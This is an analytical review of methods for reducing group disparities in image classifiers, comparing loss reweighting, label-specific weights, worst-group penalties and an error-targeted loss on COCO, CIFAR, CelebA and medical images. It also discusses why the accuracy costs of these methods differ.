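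On CelebA and UrbanCars, the reweighting methods did much worse than most of these alternatives. But Group DRO's figures are surprisingly low, given that Sagawa and colleagues had reached about 89% on CelebA and 91% on Waterbirds with the same method. Sarridis and colleagues attribute its failure on UrbanCars to the dataset's two simultaneous biases, but that cannot explain the low results on CelebA and Waterbirds, which have one bias each.

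The training settings are a better explanation. On all three datasets, the benchmark used a weight decay of 0.0001 for every method except Just Train Twice. With this usual, weak regularisation, Sagawa and colleagues had also found Group DRO no better than ordinary training on CelebA. Just Train Twice used a weight decay of 1 and was the best of the four reweighting methods on CelebA and UrbanCars. The results therefore show how reweighting performs with weak regularisation more than how well it can perform. The benchmark also does not report results for ordinary training, so the scores of about 94% on Waterbirds do not show how much any method improved on that baseline.

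De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, keep all the parameters of an ordinarily trained network fixed and learn which neurons and filters to switch off. They make this selection using a loss that weights each combination of class and group by the inverse of its size. With two classes and a misleading feature that matches the class in 95% of images, an image that breaks the pattern counts 19 times as much as one that follows it.

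De Moura Matos and colleagues report that the remaining subnetworks are competitive with the best existing methods, and better once fine-tuned. Reweighting alone does not explain these results, because the loss also penalises the network for encoding group information internally. But the search can only switch parts of the network off, so it has less freedom to memorise the few exceptions than training all the parameters would, which may help reweighting keep its effect.

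## Multi-label tasks: weights for each label, and results

In a multi-label task, one photograph can show a woman, skis and a handbag. A weight on the photograph multiplies the loss for every label, so raising it to improve the detection of skis in photographs of women also increases the loss for the handbag. Separate weights for each label avoid this, but many of those weights then depend on very few images.

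### One weight per image or one per label

Let $\ell_{ik}$ be the binary cross-entropy for label $k$ on image $i$. With one weight per image, training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_k \ell_{ik}$$

With separate weights, the weight depends on the label, the group $g_i$ of the image, and whether the label is present:

$$\sum_i \sum_k w_{k,\,g_i,\,y_{ik}}\; \ell_{ik}$$

Suppose 80 photographs show men with skis and 20 show women with skis. Handbags appear in 10 photographs of men and 60 of women, including 10 of the women with skis. To balance the skis label, the developer gives the photographs of women with skis a weight of 4, either on the whole image or on the skis label alone. The table shows the weighted totals.

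| Weighting | Men with skis | Women with skis | Men with handbags | Women with handbags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Whole image | 80 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Skis label only | 80 | 80 | 10 | 60 |

Both weightings balance the skis, but the image weight makes the handbags less balanced, raising the ratio from 6 women per man to 9. Suppose the network gives the skis a probability of 0.4 and the handbag 0.6 in a photograph of a woman with both objects. The unweighted losses are 0.92 for the skis and 0.51 for the handbag. The image weight raises them to 3.67 and 2.04, while the label weight raises only the loss for the skis.

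A loss weight for the skis label can still affect the model's predictions for handbags, because the labels share layers. The developer can prevent this by keeping the shared layers fixed and retraining only the last layer, where each label has its own parameters.

A label weight can also be independent of who is in the picture. *FairPO* (2025) divides the labels of COCO and NUS-WIDE, a dataset with 81 labels, into a privileged set and the rest. Its baselines include a fixed extra weight on the privileged labels and a version of Group DRO that compares the two sets. Its groups are sets of labels, so treating them equally does not imply that men and women are treated equally.

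### Balancing every label by gender

Removing an image is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) removed images to balance all the object labels in COCO at once. They started with 16,225 training images of men and 6,601 of women, and removed images until no object appeared with one gender more than $\alpha$ times as often as with the other. Each removal changes the counts for every object in the picture, and the closest they got to exact balance ($\alpha = 1$) was a ratio of 1.08, with 3,078 images of each gender left.

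They measured bias by how well a second network, the attacker, could predict a person's gender from a list of objects. The attacker's data had equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy was 50%. One attacker used the true labels and another used the classifier's scores. Since a classifier's mistakes also hide information about gender, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. They call the remaining difference between the two attackers' accuracies bias amplification. The table gives all values in percent or percentage points.

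| Training images | Guessed from true labels | Guessed from flipped labels | Guessed from classifier's scores | Bias amplification | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 58.2 |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 62.0 | 57.5 | 67.8 | 10.3 | 57.0 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 56.8 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 9.7 | 56.2 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 48.2 |

In the most balanced dataset, the true labels contained almost no information about gender, but the classifier's scores still contained some, and bias amplification was no lower than before balancing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. For example, suppose a dataset shows equally many men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and appear more often with women in general. A classifier that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking too often for women. Loss weights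 that balance the same label counts would not account for the children either.

The size of the amplification is less certain. The attacker using the true labels received only whether each object was present, while the attacker using the classifier's output received continuous scores, which can carry more information. Some of the ten points may come from this difference. Leakage does not measure errors, so these results do not show whether the classifier made more mistakes for women or for men.

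Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which penalises the network when another network can predict gender from its internal features. Adversarial training on the last convolutional layer reduced bias amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points, but also lowered mAP from 58.2% to 56.4%. Blacking out the people in the images reduced amplification to 5.3 points, but mAP fell to 47.4%. In a model that also predicted gender, amplification was 12.9 points without the prediction adjustment method from *Men Also Like Shopping* and 13.2 points with it.

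### Too few images for each label and group

Each label, group and label value needs its own weight, so the number of weights grows quickly. COCO's 80 labels and two genders require 320. Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Beyond What You See*, studied 14 labels on chest X-rays and eight groups defined by race, income and health insurance, which would require 224. Their groups contain between 5,261 and 50,499 images. (The eight counts add up to 156,497, not the 193,730 that they state.)

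They handled labels and groups in separate steps instead of setting all these weights. They first trained a network with the positive examples of each label weighted by the number of X-rays without any finding divided by the number with that label. If 60,000 X-rays showed no finding and 3,000 showed a fracture, each fracture would count 20 times. They then retrained only the network's last layer, using 2,500 X-rays from each group.

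During retraining, they also added a gap penalty for each label and group. For missed findings, with $s_{ik}$ as the predicted probability, it is

$$\left| \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} y_{ik}(1-s_{ik}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{\bar g}} \sum_{i \notin g} y_{ik}(1-s_{ik}) \right|$$

where $n_g$ and $n_{\bar g}$ count the images inside and outside the group. A matching term covers false alarms. Moukheiber and colleagues call the two terms false negative and false positive rates, but the formula divides by all the images in a group instead of only those with the finding. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of everyone else have a fracture, and the network misses 30% of fractures in both. The miss rates are equal, yet the penalty is 0.03. It can therefore push a network away from equalized odds when a disease is more common in one group.

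The table shows the results. The equalized-odds gap is computed for each label and then averaged over the labels. For one label, it is the range across the eight groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever range is larger.

| Method | AUC | Weighted accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.7861 | 0.6438 | 0.4243 |
| Last layer retrained, groups unbalanced | 0.7800 | 0.6292 | 0.3811 |
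| Last layer retrained, groups balanced | 0.7806 | 0.6526 | 0.3677 |
| Balanced groups and gap penalty | 0.7763 | 0.6045 | 0.3224 |

The full method reduced the gap by 0.102. Retraining on unbalanced groups accounted for 0.043 of this, and balancing the groups added only 0.013. The last step added 0.045 but reduced weighted accuracy by almost five points.

Moukheiber and colleagues rank the full method first, with a combined score (accuracy minus gap) of 0.282. They report 0.258 for balancing the groups without the penalty, but subtracting the gap from the accuracy in their table gives 0.285. Unless the accuracy or gap in the table is wrong, balancing alone scored slightly higher than the full method.

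The small cells also make the gaps hard to measure. If the smallest group has the same share of the 2,500 test X-rays as it has in training, it contributes about 84, and a finding present in 5% of them appears in only four. One more missed case then lowers the true positive rate by 25 points. The measured gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates among eight groups, so chance makes it larger for every method.

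### Borrowing from similar label sets

The shortage is worse when fairness concerns an exact set of labels, such as images that contain a person and skis and nothing else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SimFair*, estimate the gap for such a set by also using images with similar labels. They measure similarity with the Jaccard score $J$, the number of labels that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. An image then gets the weight

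$$s_\gamma = e^{\gamma(J-1)}$$

The table shows the weights if the target set is person and skis.

| Labels in the image | $J$ | Weight, $\gamma = 1$ | Weight, $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, skis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person, skis, backpack | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Person | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Bus | 0 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

SimFair penalises the difference between each group's weighted average prediction and the overall weighted average. The weights affect only this penalty, not the ordinary loss. At $\gamma = 0$ every image counts equally, which gives demographic parity. When $\gamma$ is very large, only images whose labels exactly match the target set count, which gives equal opportunity for that set. Values in between make the estimate more stable but can bias it, because a network may treat men and women alike when they have skis but differently when they also have a backpack.

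Liu and colleagues tested SimFair on tabular data, not images. They turned the Adult census records into a multi-label task by predicting income, type of employer and occupation, and compared two age groups. For the 18th most common of 152 label sets, the equal opportunity gap was 0.095 without a penalty, 0.066 with a direct penalty on exact matches, and 0.027 with SimFair at $\gamma = 10$.

On records of credit-card customers, the direct penalty did not reduce the gap for a rare label set, which stayed at 0.241. SimFair reduced it to 0.192 at best, but a plain demographic parity penalty also reduced it, to 0.202. On that dataset, using more data helped more than choosing similar label sets.

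### Improving one label at the expense of another

Even with enough images, a developer has to combine the results for all the labels into one objective. Blanzeisky and Cunningham, in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that an average can improve because one label gets much better while others get worse. They used 34 attributes in CelebA, with men and women as the groups, and measured how far the predictions for a label differ from the true distribution:

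$$\text{UEI} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{y,s} \sqrt{P(\hat{Y}=y, S=s)\, P(Y=y, S=s)}}$$

Here $S$ is gender. The underestimation index (UEI) is zero when the classifier predicts the label for the right number of men and women, even if it labels the wrong people. For example, a classifier that misses ten bald men and labels ten other men as bald still has a UEI of zero.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham first trained a ResNet-50 for accuracy alone. They then adjusted its final layers with particle swarm optimisation, which tries many settings at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far. This search needs no gradient, so it can use counts of decisions directly. Its two objectives were a weighted sum of the labels' UEI values and a weighted sum of their accuracies.

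The index for "big lips" fell from a high value almost to zero, but it rose for "bald", "oval face" and "gray hair", which had started lower. Blanzeisky and Cunningham compare this to whack-a-mole and attribute it to the use of averages.

The choice of weights probably contributed. Each label's index is weighted by one over the label's accuracy, so the weight does not depend on how unfair the label currently is. A label with 70% accuracy gets a weight of 1.43 and one with 95% accuracy gets 1.05, so the weighted sum is close to a plain one.

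The solution was to give each label its own final layer and search for each layer's settings separately, keeping the shared layers fixed. This reduced the index without the same trade-off between labels, but accuracy fell by about 5%.

### Decisions that combine several labels

A system may combine its predictions for all the labels into one decision. For example, a hospital could send an X-ray for urgent review if the classifier predicts any of several findings. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2022) studies such decisions and compares false positive rates between groups.

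Equal rates on each label do not guarantee equal rates on the combined decision. For example, a classifier for pneumonia and fractures might send patients to urgent review if it predicts either condition. Suppose there are 100 healthy patients in each of two groups, and in both groups it wrongly predicts pneumonia for 10 patients and a fracture for 10. If the same 10 patients in the first group get both false alarms, 10% of that group goes to urgent review. If the false alarms in the second group fall on different patients, 20% of that group does.

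The obvious remedy is to add a separate penalty for each label and group. In the version that Atwood and colleagues started from, each penalty compares the score distributions of two groups and needs its own set of images in every batch, so 100 labels and 4 groups would require 400 sets per batch.

They made two changes. First, they computed every label's penalty from examples where all labels are truly absent, the only ones that can produce a false positive on the combined decision. If the classifier never predicts two labels together, the combined false positive rate is the sum of the labels' rates, so equal rates across groups on each label guarantee an equal combined rate. Real classifiers rarely meet this condition, and the X-ray example does not. Second, they used one randomly chosen group at each training step instead of all groups.

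Atwood and colleagues tested the method on text comments and on a commercial system that checks content against product rules. The original penalties made training the commercial system too slow to be practical. With both changes, training ran at 86% of its normal speed. The ratio of a minority group's false positive rate to the baseline population's fell by 35% for one group and 17% for another. The average area under the precision-recall curve fell by 4%.

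The method suits tasks where most examples have no positive label. It would be hard to apply to COCO because nearly every image contains at least one labelled object.

### The error-targeted loss on COCO

The error-targeted loss of Zhong and colleagues worked much better on COCO than on the CIFAR datasets. They trained one ResNet-50 on the ordinary labels and one with the gender labels, each for 12 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned each network five times per method, for 6 more passes each time. The table shows the average confusion disparity.

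| Method | Person and clock, with respect to bus | Man and woman, with respect to skis |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.2366 | 0.2521 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.2314 | 0.2501 |
| Error-targeted loss | 0.1240 | 0.1370 |
| Oversampling | 0.2483 | 0.2437 |
| Centroid distance | 0.1949 | 0.1311 |
| Weighted batch normalisation | 0.1722 | 0.1771 |
| Output scaling | 0.1151 | 0 |

The error-targeted loss reduced the disparity by 46% for person, clock and bus, and by 45% for man, woman and skis, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. All five runs with the error-targeted loss had a smaller disparity than every run of ordinary fine-tuning. For person, clock and bus, mAP went from 0.6614 to 0.6613. For man, woman and skis, mAP was 0.6708, which was not significantly different from ordinary fine-tuning (p = 0.296).

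No other method significantly reduced both disparities without significantly reducing mAP. Output scaling reached lower disparities, but it can do so by deleting correct labels. Oversampling did not help with either triplet. In the tuning runs, its strongest setting raised the disparity for the person, clock and bus triplet to 0.3483, which is the kind of harm Tian warned of in multi-label tasks.

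The loss also reduced confusion within single pairs, from 0.2329 to 0.1244 for person and bus, and from 0.0394 to 0.0225 for woman and handbag. One figure in the woman and handbag comparison must be wrong, because Zhong and colleagues report the same average and standard deviation for weighted batch normalisation as for the error-targeted loss, but rank weighted batch normalisation ahead.

Zhong and colleagues also repaired two pairs at once, person with bus and mouse with keyboard. The average confusion was 0.2266 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.1307 with the error-targeted loss, a reduction of 42%, while mAP went from 0.6614 to 0.6611. The original network's average confusion was 0.2013, so ordinary fine-tuning had made it worse, and the reduction relative to the original network is 35%. They report only the average, not how much each pair improved.

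Since type 2 confusion ignores missed objects, a network that simply predicted buses less often would also score better. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many real buses or skis the repaired networks missed. They do show one encouraging example, a picture of men and women with skis in which the repaired network detected the women and the original network did not.

### Penalising the worst group for each label

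The error-targeted loss addresses confused objects, not equalized odds. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty aimed at equalized odds for several labels and several demographic attributes at once.

They argue that AUC can hide disparities between groups. Suppose a network gives every patient in one group a slightly lower score than similar patients in another. The order within each group stays the same, so both groups have the same AUC. But with a single threshold for everyone, the network misses more disease in the first group and raises more false alarms in the second.

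The penalty uses a single list of groups covering all age bands, races and sexes, so a white woman aged 70 belongs to three groups. For each label, training repeats the following steps on every batch.

1. Among the images that have the label, find the group with the lowest average probability, $g^+$. This group is at most risk of missed disease.
2. Among the images without the label, find the group with the highest average probability, $g^-$. This group is at most risk of false alarms.
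3. Compare the lowest scores in $g^+$ with the highest scores among all images without the label, and the highest scores in $g^-$ with the lowest among all images that have it.
4. Add a penalty if the scores overlap or are too close together.

Using only the single highest and lowest scores would make training depend on two images at a time. Kurian and colleagues therefore use the log-sum-exp function, $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, a smooth approximation of the maximum. If $z_i$ is the score of image $i$ for the label, the two margins are

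$$m^+ = \log \sum_{y_i=0} e^{z_i} + \log \sum_{y_i=1,\; i \in g^+} e^{-z_i}$$

$$m^- = \log \sum_{y_i=0,\; i \in g^-} e^{z_i} + \log \sum_{y_i=1} e^{-z_i}$$

A hinge, $\max(0, m)$, removes the penalty when a margin is negative. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda^+ \max(0, m^+) + \lambda^- \max(0, m^-)$$

with all three terms averaged over the labels.

Suppose three images without the label score 0.5, −1 and −2, and two images from $g^+$ with the label score 1 and −0.5. The highest score without the label exceeds the lowest score with it by 1. The smooth margin is 0.77 + 0.70, or 1.47. Its gradient puts 77% of the downward push on the image that scores 0.5 and 82% of the upward push on the one that scores −0.5. The penalty therefore acts like a separate set of weights for each label, with the largest weights on the hardest images.

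The hinge switches off later than its description suggests, because log-sum-exp grows with the number of images. If a batch has 48 images without the label and 4 from $g^+$ with it, and the scores within each set are equal, the margin is $\log(48 \times 4)$, or about 5.3, minus the difference between the two scores. Even if the network ranks every image correctly, the penalty continues until the scores are 5.3 apart, for example at probabilities of about 0.07 and 0.93.

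Unlike a gap penalty, this loss never subtracts one group's result from another's, so it does not directly reward the network for doing worse on the better-off group. It also does not account for combinations of attributes, so a network could do poorly on older Black women even if its averages for older people, Black people and women were all acceptable. Kurian and colleagues suggest that the method still helps in such cases, because the most difficult images may come from people in several disadvantaged groups.

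The reweighted loss was tested on two medical datasets, with age, race and sex as the attributes. The single-label task was to detect glaucoma in 3,300 maps of the retina. The multi-label task was to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and partial lung collapse in 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Every method was trained with six random seeds, and the thresholds were chosen on validation images.

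Their measure of disparity uses ratios:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g} \right)$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Small differences can weigh heavily when false alarms are rare. If two groups have true positive rates of 0.8 and 0.9 and false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the disparity is 0.31, and most of it comes from the false positives. The table averages this measure over age, race and sex.

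| Method | Glaucoma, disparity | Glaucoma, change in AUC | Chest X-rays, disparity | Chest X-rays, change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| FairBatch | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
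| Worst-group penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The worst-group penalty had the lowest average disparity and the smallest loss of AUC on both datasets. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.845 for glaucoma and 0.749 for the X-rays. On glaucoma, using the terms for missed disease and false alarms together gave a lower disparity than using only the term for missed disease (0.255) or only the term for false alarms (0.248).

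The advantage varied by attribute. For age on the glaucoma images, the mutual-information penalty had a disparity of 0.258, compared with 0.269. For sex on the X-rays, adversarial training had a disparity of 0.044, compared with 0.054. For race on the X-rays, the worst-group penalty had a lower disparity than adversarial training (0.174 against 0.203), but the standard errors of 0.042 and 0.054 were too large to tell which method did better.

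The comparison with the other reweighting methods also depends on tuning. Kurian and colleagues describe how they chose the strength of their own penalty but not how they tuned the other methods, and Group DRO in particular can fail without strong regularisation or early stopping. The X-ray results cover only patients with at least one of the three findings, so they may not apply to screening healthy people.

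Kurian and colleagues say their method does not help one group at the expense of another, but they publish only ratios between groups, which cannot rule out levelling down.

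## Why the accuracy cost differs between the two settings

On COCO, the error-targeted loss nearly halved the confusion disparity with no significant loss of mAP. On the CIFAR datasets, it reduced disparities only slightly and usually lowered accuracy. These results use the values of the mixing parameter ρ selected by the tuning rule, mostly 0.9, which gives the mildest correction. The tuning runs also include values down to 0.1, where the correction is strongest and the two settings differ far more.

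### From a mild correction to a strong one

Zhong and colleagues trained once with each value of ρ. The table shows the triplet loss for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on COCO with gender labels.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 disparity | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 disparity | COCO mAP | COCO disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 87.5% | 0.074 | 69.9% | 0.070 | 0.6701 | 0.252 |
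| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.6% | 0.084 | 70.5% | 0.050 | 0.6708 | 0.261 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.060 | 67.1% | 0.070 | 0.6707 | 0.150 |
| ρ = 0.7 | 82.1% | 0.072 | 62.1% | 0.105 | 0.6704 | 0.122 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 76.2% | 0.102 | 57.6% | 0.090 | 0.6702 | 0.104 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 67.8% | 0.116 | 14.0% | 0.175 | 0.6700 | 0.088 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 51.0% | 0.114 | 2.3% | 0.060 | 0.6698 | 0.094 |

A single run is weak evidence for any one cell, but the pattern is consistent. On all four CIFAR networks, every reduction in ρ lowered accuracy. On COCO without gender labels, reducing ρ from 0.9 to 0.1 lowered mAP only from 0.6613 to 0.6610, while the disparity fell from 0.124 to 0.019.

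In the CIFAR-10 columns, the original ResNet-18 had higher accuracy and lower disparity than the reweighted model at ρ = 0.5 and below, so these results don't show a trade-off between the two.

A network can have a low disparity and still classify poorly. At ρ = 0.1, VGG-11 had a disparity of exactly zero, but its accuracy was 10%, which is chance for ten equal classes. The figures fit a network that labels every picture "dog". Such a network mistakes every cat and every bird for a dog and never makes the reverse mistakes, so both confusions are 0.5 and their difference is zero. The CIFAR-100 network at ρ = 0.1 also had a lower disparity than the original, but its accuracy was 2.3%.

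Zhong and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR results to unstable retraining, but do not explain why retraining was unstable on CIFAR and not on COCO. The explanations below are inferences from their published figures and the loss formulas. None of their experiments was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Damage to a few labels out of many

An average over many labels can stay almost unchanged when results for a few of them get worse. If the labels man, woman and skis each lost 0.10 in average precision, the mean over all 81 labels would fall by only 0.3/81, or about 0.0037.

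But the observed fall is smaller still. mAP fell by 0.0009 between ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, which is a total of 0.073 across all 81 labels. Even if the three targeted labels account for all of it, they lost an average of only about 0.024 each. They could have lost more only if other labels improved.

The CIFAR-100 result is a stronger objection to the dilution explanation, because CIFAR-100 dilutes damage even more than COCO does. The three targeted classes make up 3% of the test images, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most three points, but ResNet-34 lost 68. On CIFAR-10, the three targeted classes make up 30% of the images, and ResNet-18 lost 36 points. In both cases, the damage must have spread to classes that the repair never targeted. Dilution therefore explains little of the difference between the two settings, and it remains unclear why the damage spread on CIFAR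 and apparently not on COCO.

### What mAP can and cannot register

mAP depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it would not change if fine-tuning lowered every image's "bus" score by the same amount. But the network would miss more real buses, and its type 2 confusion would fall.

Some of the success on COCO may be of this kind. Zhong and colleagues do not report true positive rates for the targeted labels, so we cannot tell from their results.

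The measure can't explain the whole difference, though. In a network as broken as VGG-11 at ρ = 0.1, the scores would probably depend little on the image. Ranking images at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the label, which is a few percent for most objects in COCO, so the mAP of 0.66 rules out such a collapse.

mAP is sensitive enough to show the harm from a poor method of reducing disparities. Oversampling at its strongest setting lowered mAP from 0.6604 to 0.6530 on COCO and from 0.6701 to 0.6589 with gender labels. These drops are many times larger than those from the error-targeted loss on the same images and with the same number of passes.

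### Which scores a reweighted image moves

The softmax makes classes compete, and the gradients show how. For an image of weight $w$ and true class $y$, the loss is

$$-w \log p_y = w\Bigl(\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y\Bigr)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the second term matters only for the true class. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} w\,(p_k - 1) & \text{if } k = y \\ w\,p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

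With sigmoids, the derivative of $s_k$ is $s_k(1-s_k)$. This factor cancels against the denominators from the logarithms, leaving

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = w\,(s_k - y_k)$$

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. The table shows two invented images with a weight of 10.

| Image | Score | Probability | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog labelled as a cat (softmax) | Dog | 0.40 | +6.0 |
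| | Cat | 0.50 | −5.0 |
| | Frog | 0.06 | −0.6 |
| | Seven other classes together | 0.04 | −0.4 |
| Woman on skis, with "man" wrongly added (sigmoids) | Woman | 0.60 | +4.0 |
| | Man | 0.70 | −7.0 |
| | Skis | 0.90 | +1.0 |
| | Car | 0.01 | −0.1 |

The gradients on the class scores sum to zero with softmax but not with sigmoid. The two settings otherwise look alike, because in both the weight multiplies the gradient on every score, and nearly all of the gradient is on the classes the model confuses.

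The two settings differ mainly in how raising one class's score affects images of other classes. Suppose reweighting raises the "dog" score by 3 on every image. A single-label classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a frog image that scored 4 for "frog" and 2 for "dog" now scores 5 for "dog" and is misclassified. A multi-label classifier scores each label separately. If the "woman" score rises by 3 on every image, an image that scored 4 for "car" still has a "car" probability of 0.98. The average precision for "woman" also stays the same, because adding 3 to every score doesn't change how the images are ranked, so the shift has no effect on mAP.

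Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses*, describe where this competition leads once training has settled. If the last layer has an adjustable constant (a bias term) for each class, the gradient for that constant must be zero, which gives one equation per class:

$$\lambda_k N_k\,(1-\bar{p}_{k\to k}) \approx \sum_{j \ne k} \lambda_j N_j\, \bar{p}_{j\to k}$$

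Here $\lambda_k$ is the weight of class $k$, $N_k$ is its number of images, and $\bar{p}_{j\to k}$ is the average probability the classifier assigns to class $k$ on images of class $j$. The left side is the probability assigned to other classes on images of class $k$, and the right side is the probability assigned to class $k$ on images of other classes.

With two classes, let $e_0$ be the average probability of class 1 on images of class 0, and $e_1$ the reverse. The weights and class sizes then fix the ratio of the two errors:

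$$\frac{e_0}{e_1} \approx \frac{N_1 \lambda_1}{N_0 \lambda_0}$$

Suppose class 0 has ten times as many images as class 1 and the weights are equal. If the network gives images of class 0 an average probability of 0.98 for their own class, the average for class 1 must be 0.80. If the average for class 0 is 0.92, the average for class 1 is 0.20. Weighting by inverse frequency makes the two averages equal. In simulations with three different weightings, Li and colleagues found ratios of 10.05, 1.00 and 0.50, where the formula predicts 10, 1 and 0.5.

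A single-label task with ten classes has only 10 equations for 90 possible confusions, so the weights do not determine where the errors go. Reweighting to reduce confusion between cats and dogs can move errors to frogs or deer. In a multi-label task, each label has its own two-class equation, so the effect of a weight on that label is easier to predict.

The result applies only loosely to the error-targeted loss, whose weights depend on individual mistakes and keep changing, but it suggests why the untargeted classes lose accuracy. At ρ = 0.1, if each added term is a true average and neither confused set is empty, dogs, cats and birds hold about 96% of the total weight. In effect, the network trains as if the data contained almost no images of untargeted classes such as frogs and trucks.

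But competition alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. With the strongest oversampling, the same three classes held 81% of the weight, and accuracy was still 83.4% on ResNet-18, 91.6% on VGG-11 and 92.9% on MobileNetV2. The increase from 81% to 96% seems too small to explain a fall to 51%, 10% and 34.5%.

Competition between classes also cannot explain differences in two-class tasks, where a softmax is equivalent to a single sigmoid. In tests by Kurian and colleagues, several reweighting methods lost more AUC on glaucoma, a two-class task, than on chest X-rays with three labels. A more likely reason for the larger loss is that the glaucoma dataset is far smaller.

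### Too few mistakes left to reweight

After 300 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, a network probably classifies almost all its training images correctly. The error-targeted loss then applies to very few images, and if it is a true average over them, each one gets a very large weight.

If the program computes the average within each batch of 128 images and one image is confused, that image would normally carry 0.8% of the weight. With the loss for a single pair, it carries 11% at ρ = 0.9 and 90% at ρ = 0.1. At the lower value, one unusual or mislabeled photograph therefore determines almost the whole training step. If the next batch contains no confused image, its step is an ordinary one at a tenth of the usual strength.

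This would produce the sudden swings that Zhong and colleagues saw, which would create new mistakes to reweight. The COCO networks trained for only 12 epochs and started with much higher confusion. They may have had more confused images per batch, which would have made each step steadier.

The order of the CIFAR-10 results weakly fits this account, since ResNet-18, initially the least accurate network, kept the most accuracy at ρ = 0.1. But test accuracy is a poor guide to how many training images a network gets wrong, and Zhong and colleagues do not report the size of the confused sets. Without those counts, the account remains a plausible guess. It also depends on the second term being a true average, which is unclear from their formula.

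### Sixty passes against six

The repairs also differed in length. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned for 60 passes on CIFAR and 6 on COCO, so the CIFAR networks processed 3 million images during the repair and the COCO networks fewer than 500,000. Relative to the original training, however, the COCO repair was longer, with half as many passes as the original, compared with a fifth as many for CIFAR.

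Training length alone did no harm, because ordinary fine-tuning and oversampling also ran for 60 passes. Long training also tends to make fixed weights matter less when a network can fit every image, but the opposite happened here. Still, 60 passes could give an unstable process more time to go wrong. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, may have contributed too. It started at 0.1 in the original CIFAR training, and Zhong and colleagues do not make clear whether the repair returned to that value.

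### The cost that any fair classifier must pay

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable however good the method is. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, define this part of the cost as

$$F(\tau) = \min_{\text{fairness} \,\ge\, \tau} \text{error} \;-\; \min \text{error}$$

The accuracy cost is the difference in accuracy between the best possible classifier overall and the best possible classifier with fairness of at least $\tau$. The cost never falls as $\tau$ rises. It is zero up to the fairness of the best overall classifier. Beyond that level, it depends on how well the features that predict the label also predict the group.

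They illustrate this with a single feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when the feature is above 0, and people whose feature is above some point $t$ belong to the second group. If $t = 0$, the label and the group coincide, and full demographic parity raises the lowest possible error rate from zero to 50%. If $t = 0.5$, full demographic parity raises it to 17%.

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and has no confusion disparity, so neither measure in itself requires a loss of accuracy in either case. Any unavoidable loss comes only from images that do not determine the label, such as a photo of a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog.

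*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy cost without training a classifier. The method needs only each image's group and its soft label, the probability $c$ that the true label is positive. The best possible classifier errs on an image with probability $\min(c, 1-c)$, so its average error on three images with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.23.

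A fairness constraint moves the threshold away from 0.5, in opposite directions for the two groups. For demographic parity with groups of equal size, the thresholds are $0.5 + \lambda$ and $0.5 - \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an image with a soft label of 0.55 in the first group changes from positive to negative, which raises the expected error on it from 0.45 to 0.55. Images with soft labels nearest 0.5 change first and add the least error, so if many images are uncertain, error rises slowly at first as the gap shrinks. The procedure estimates the thresholds on one part of the data, calculates the error and the gap on a separate part, and then searches for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired gap.

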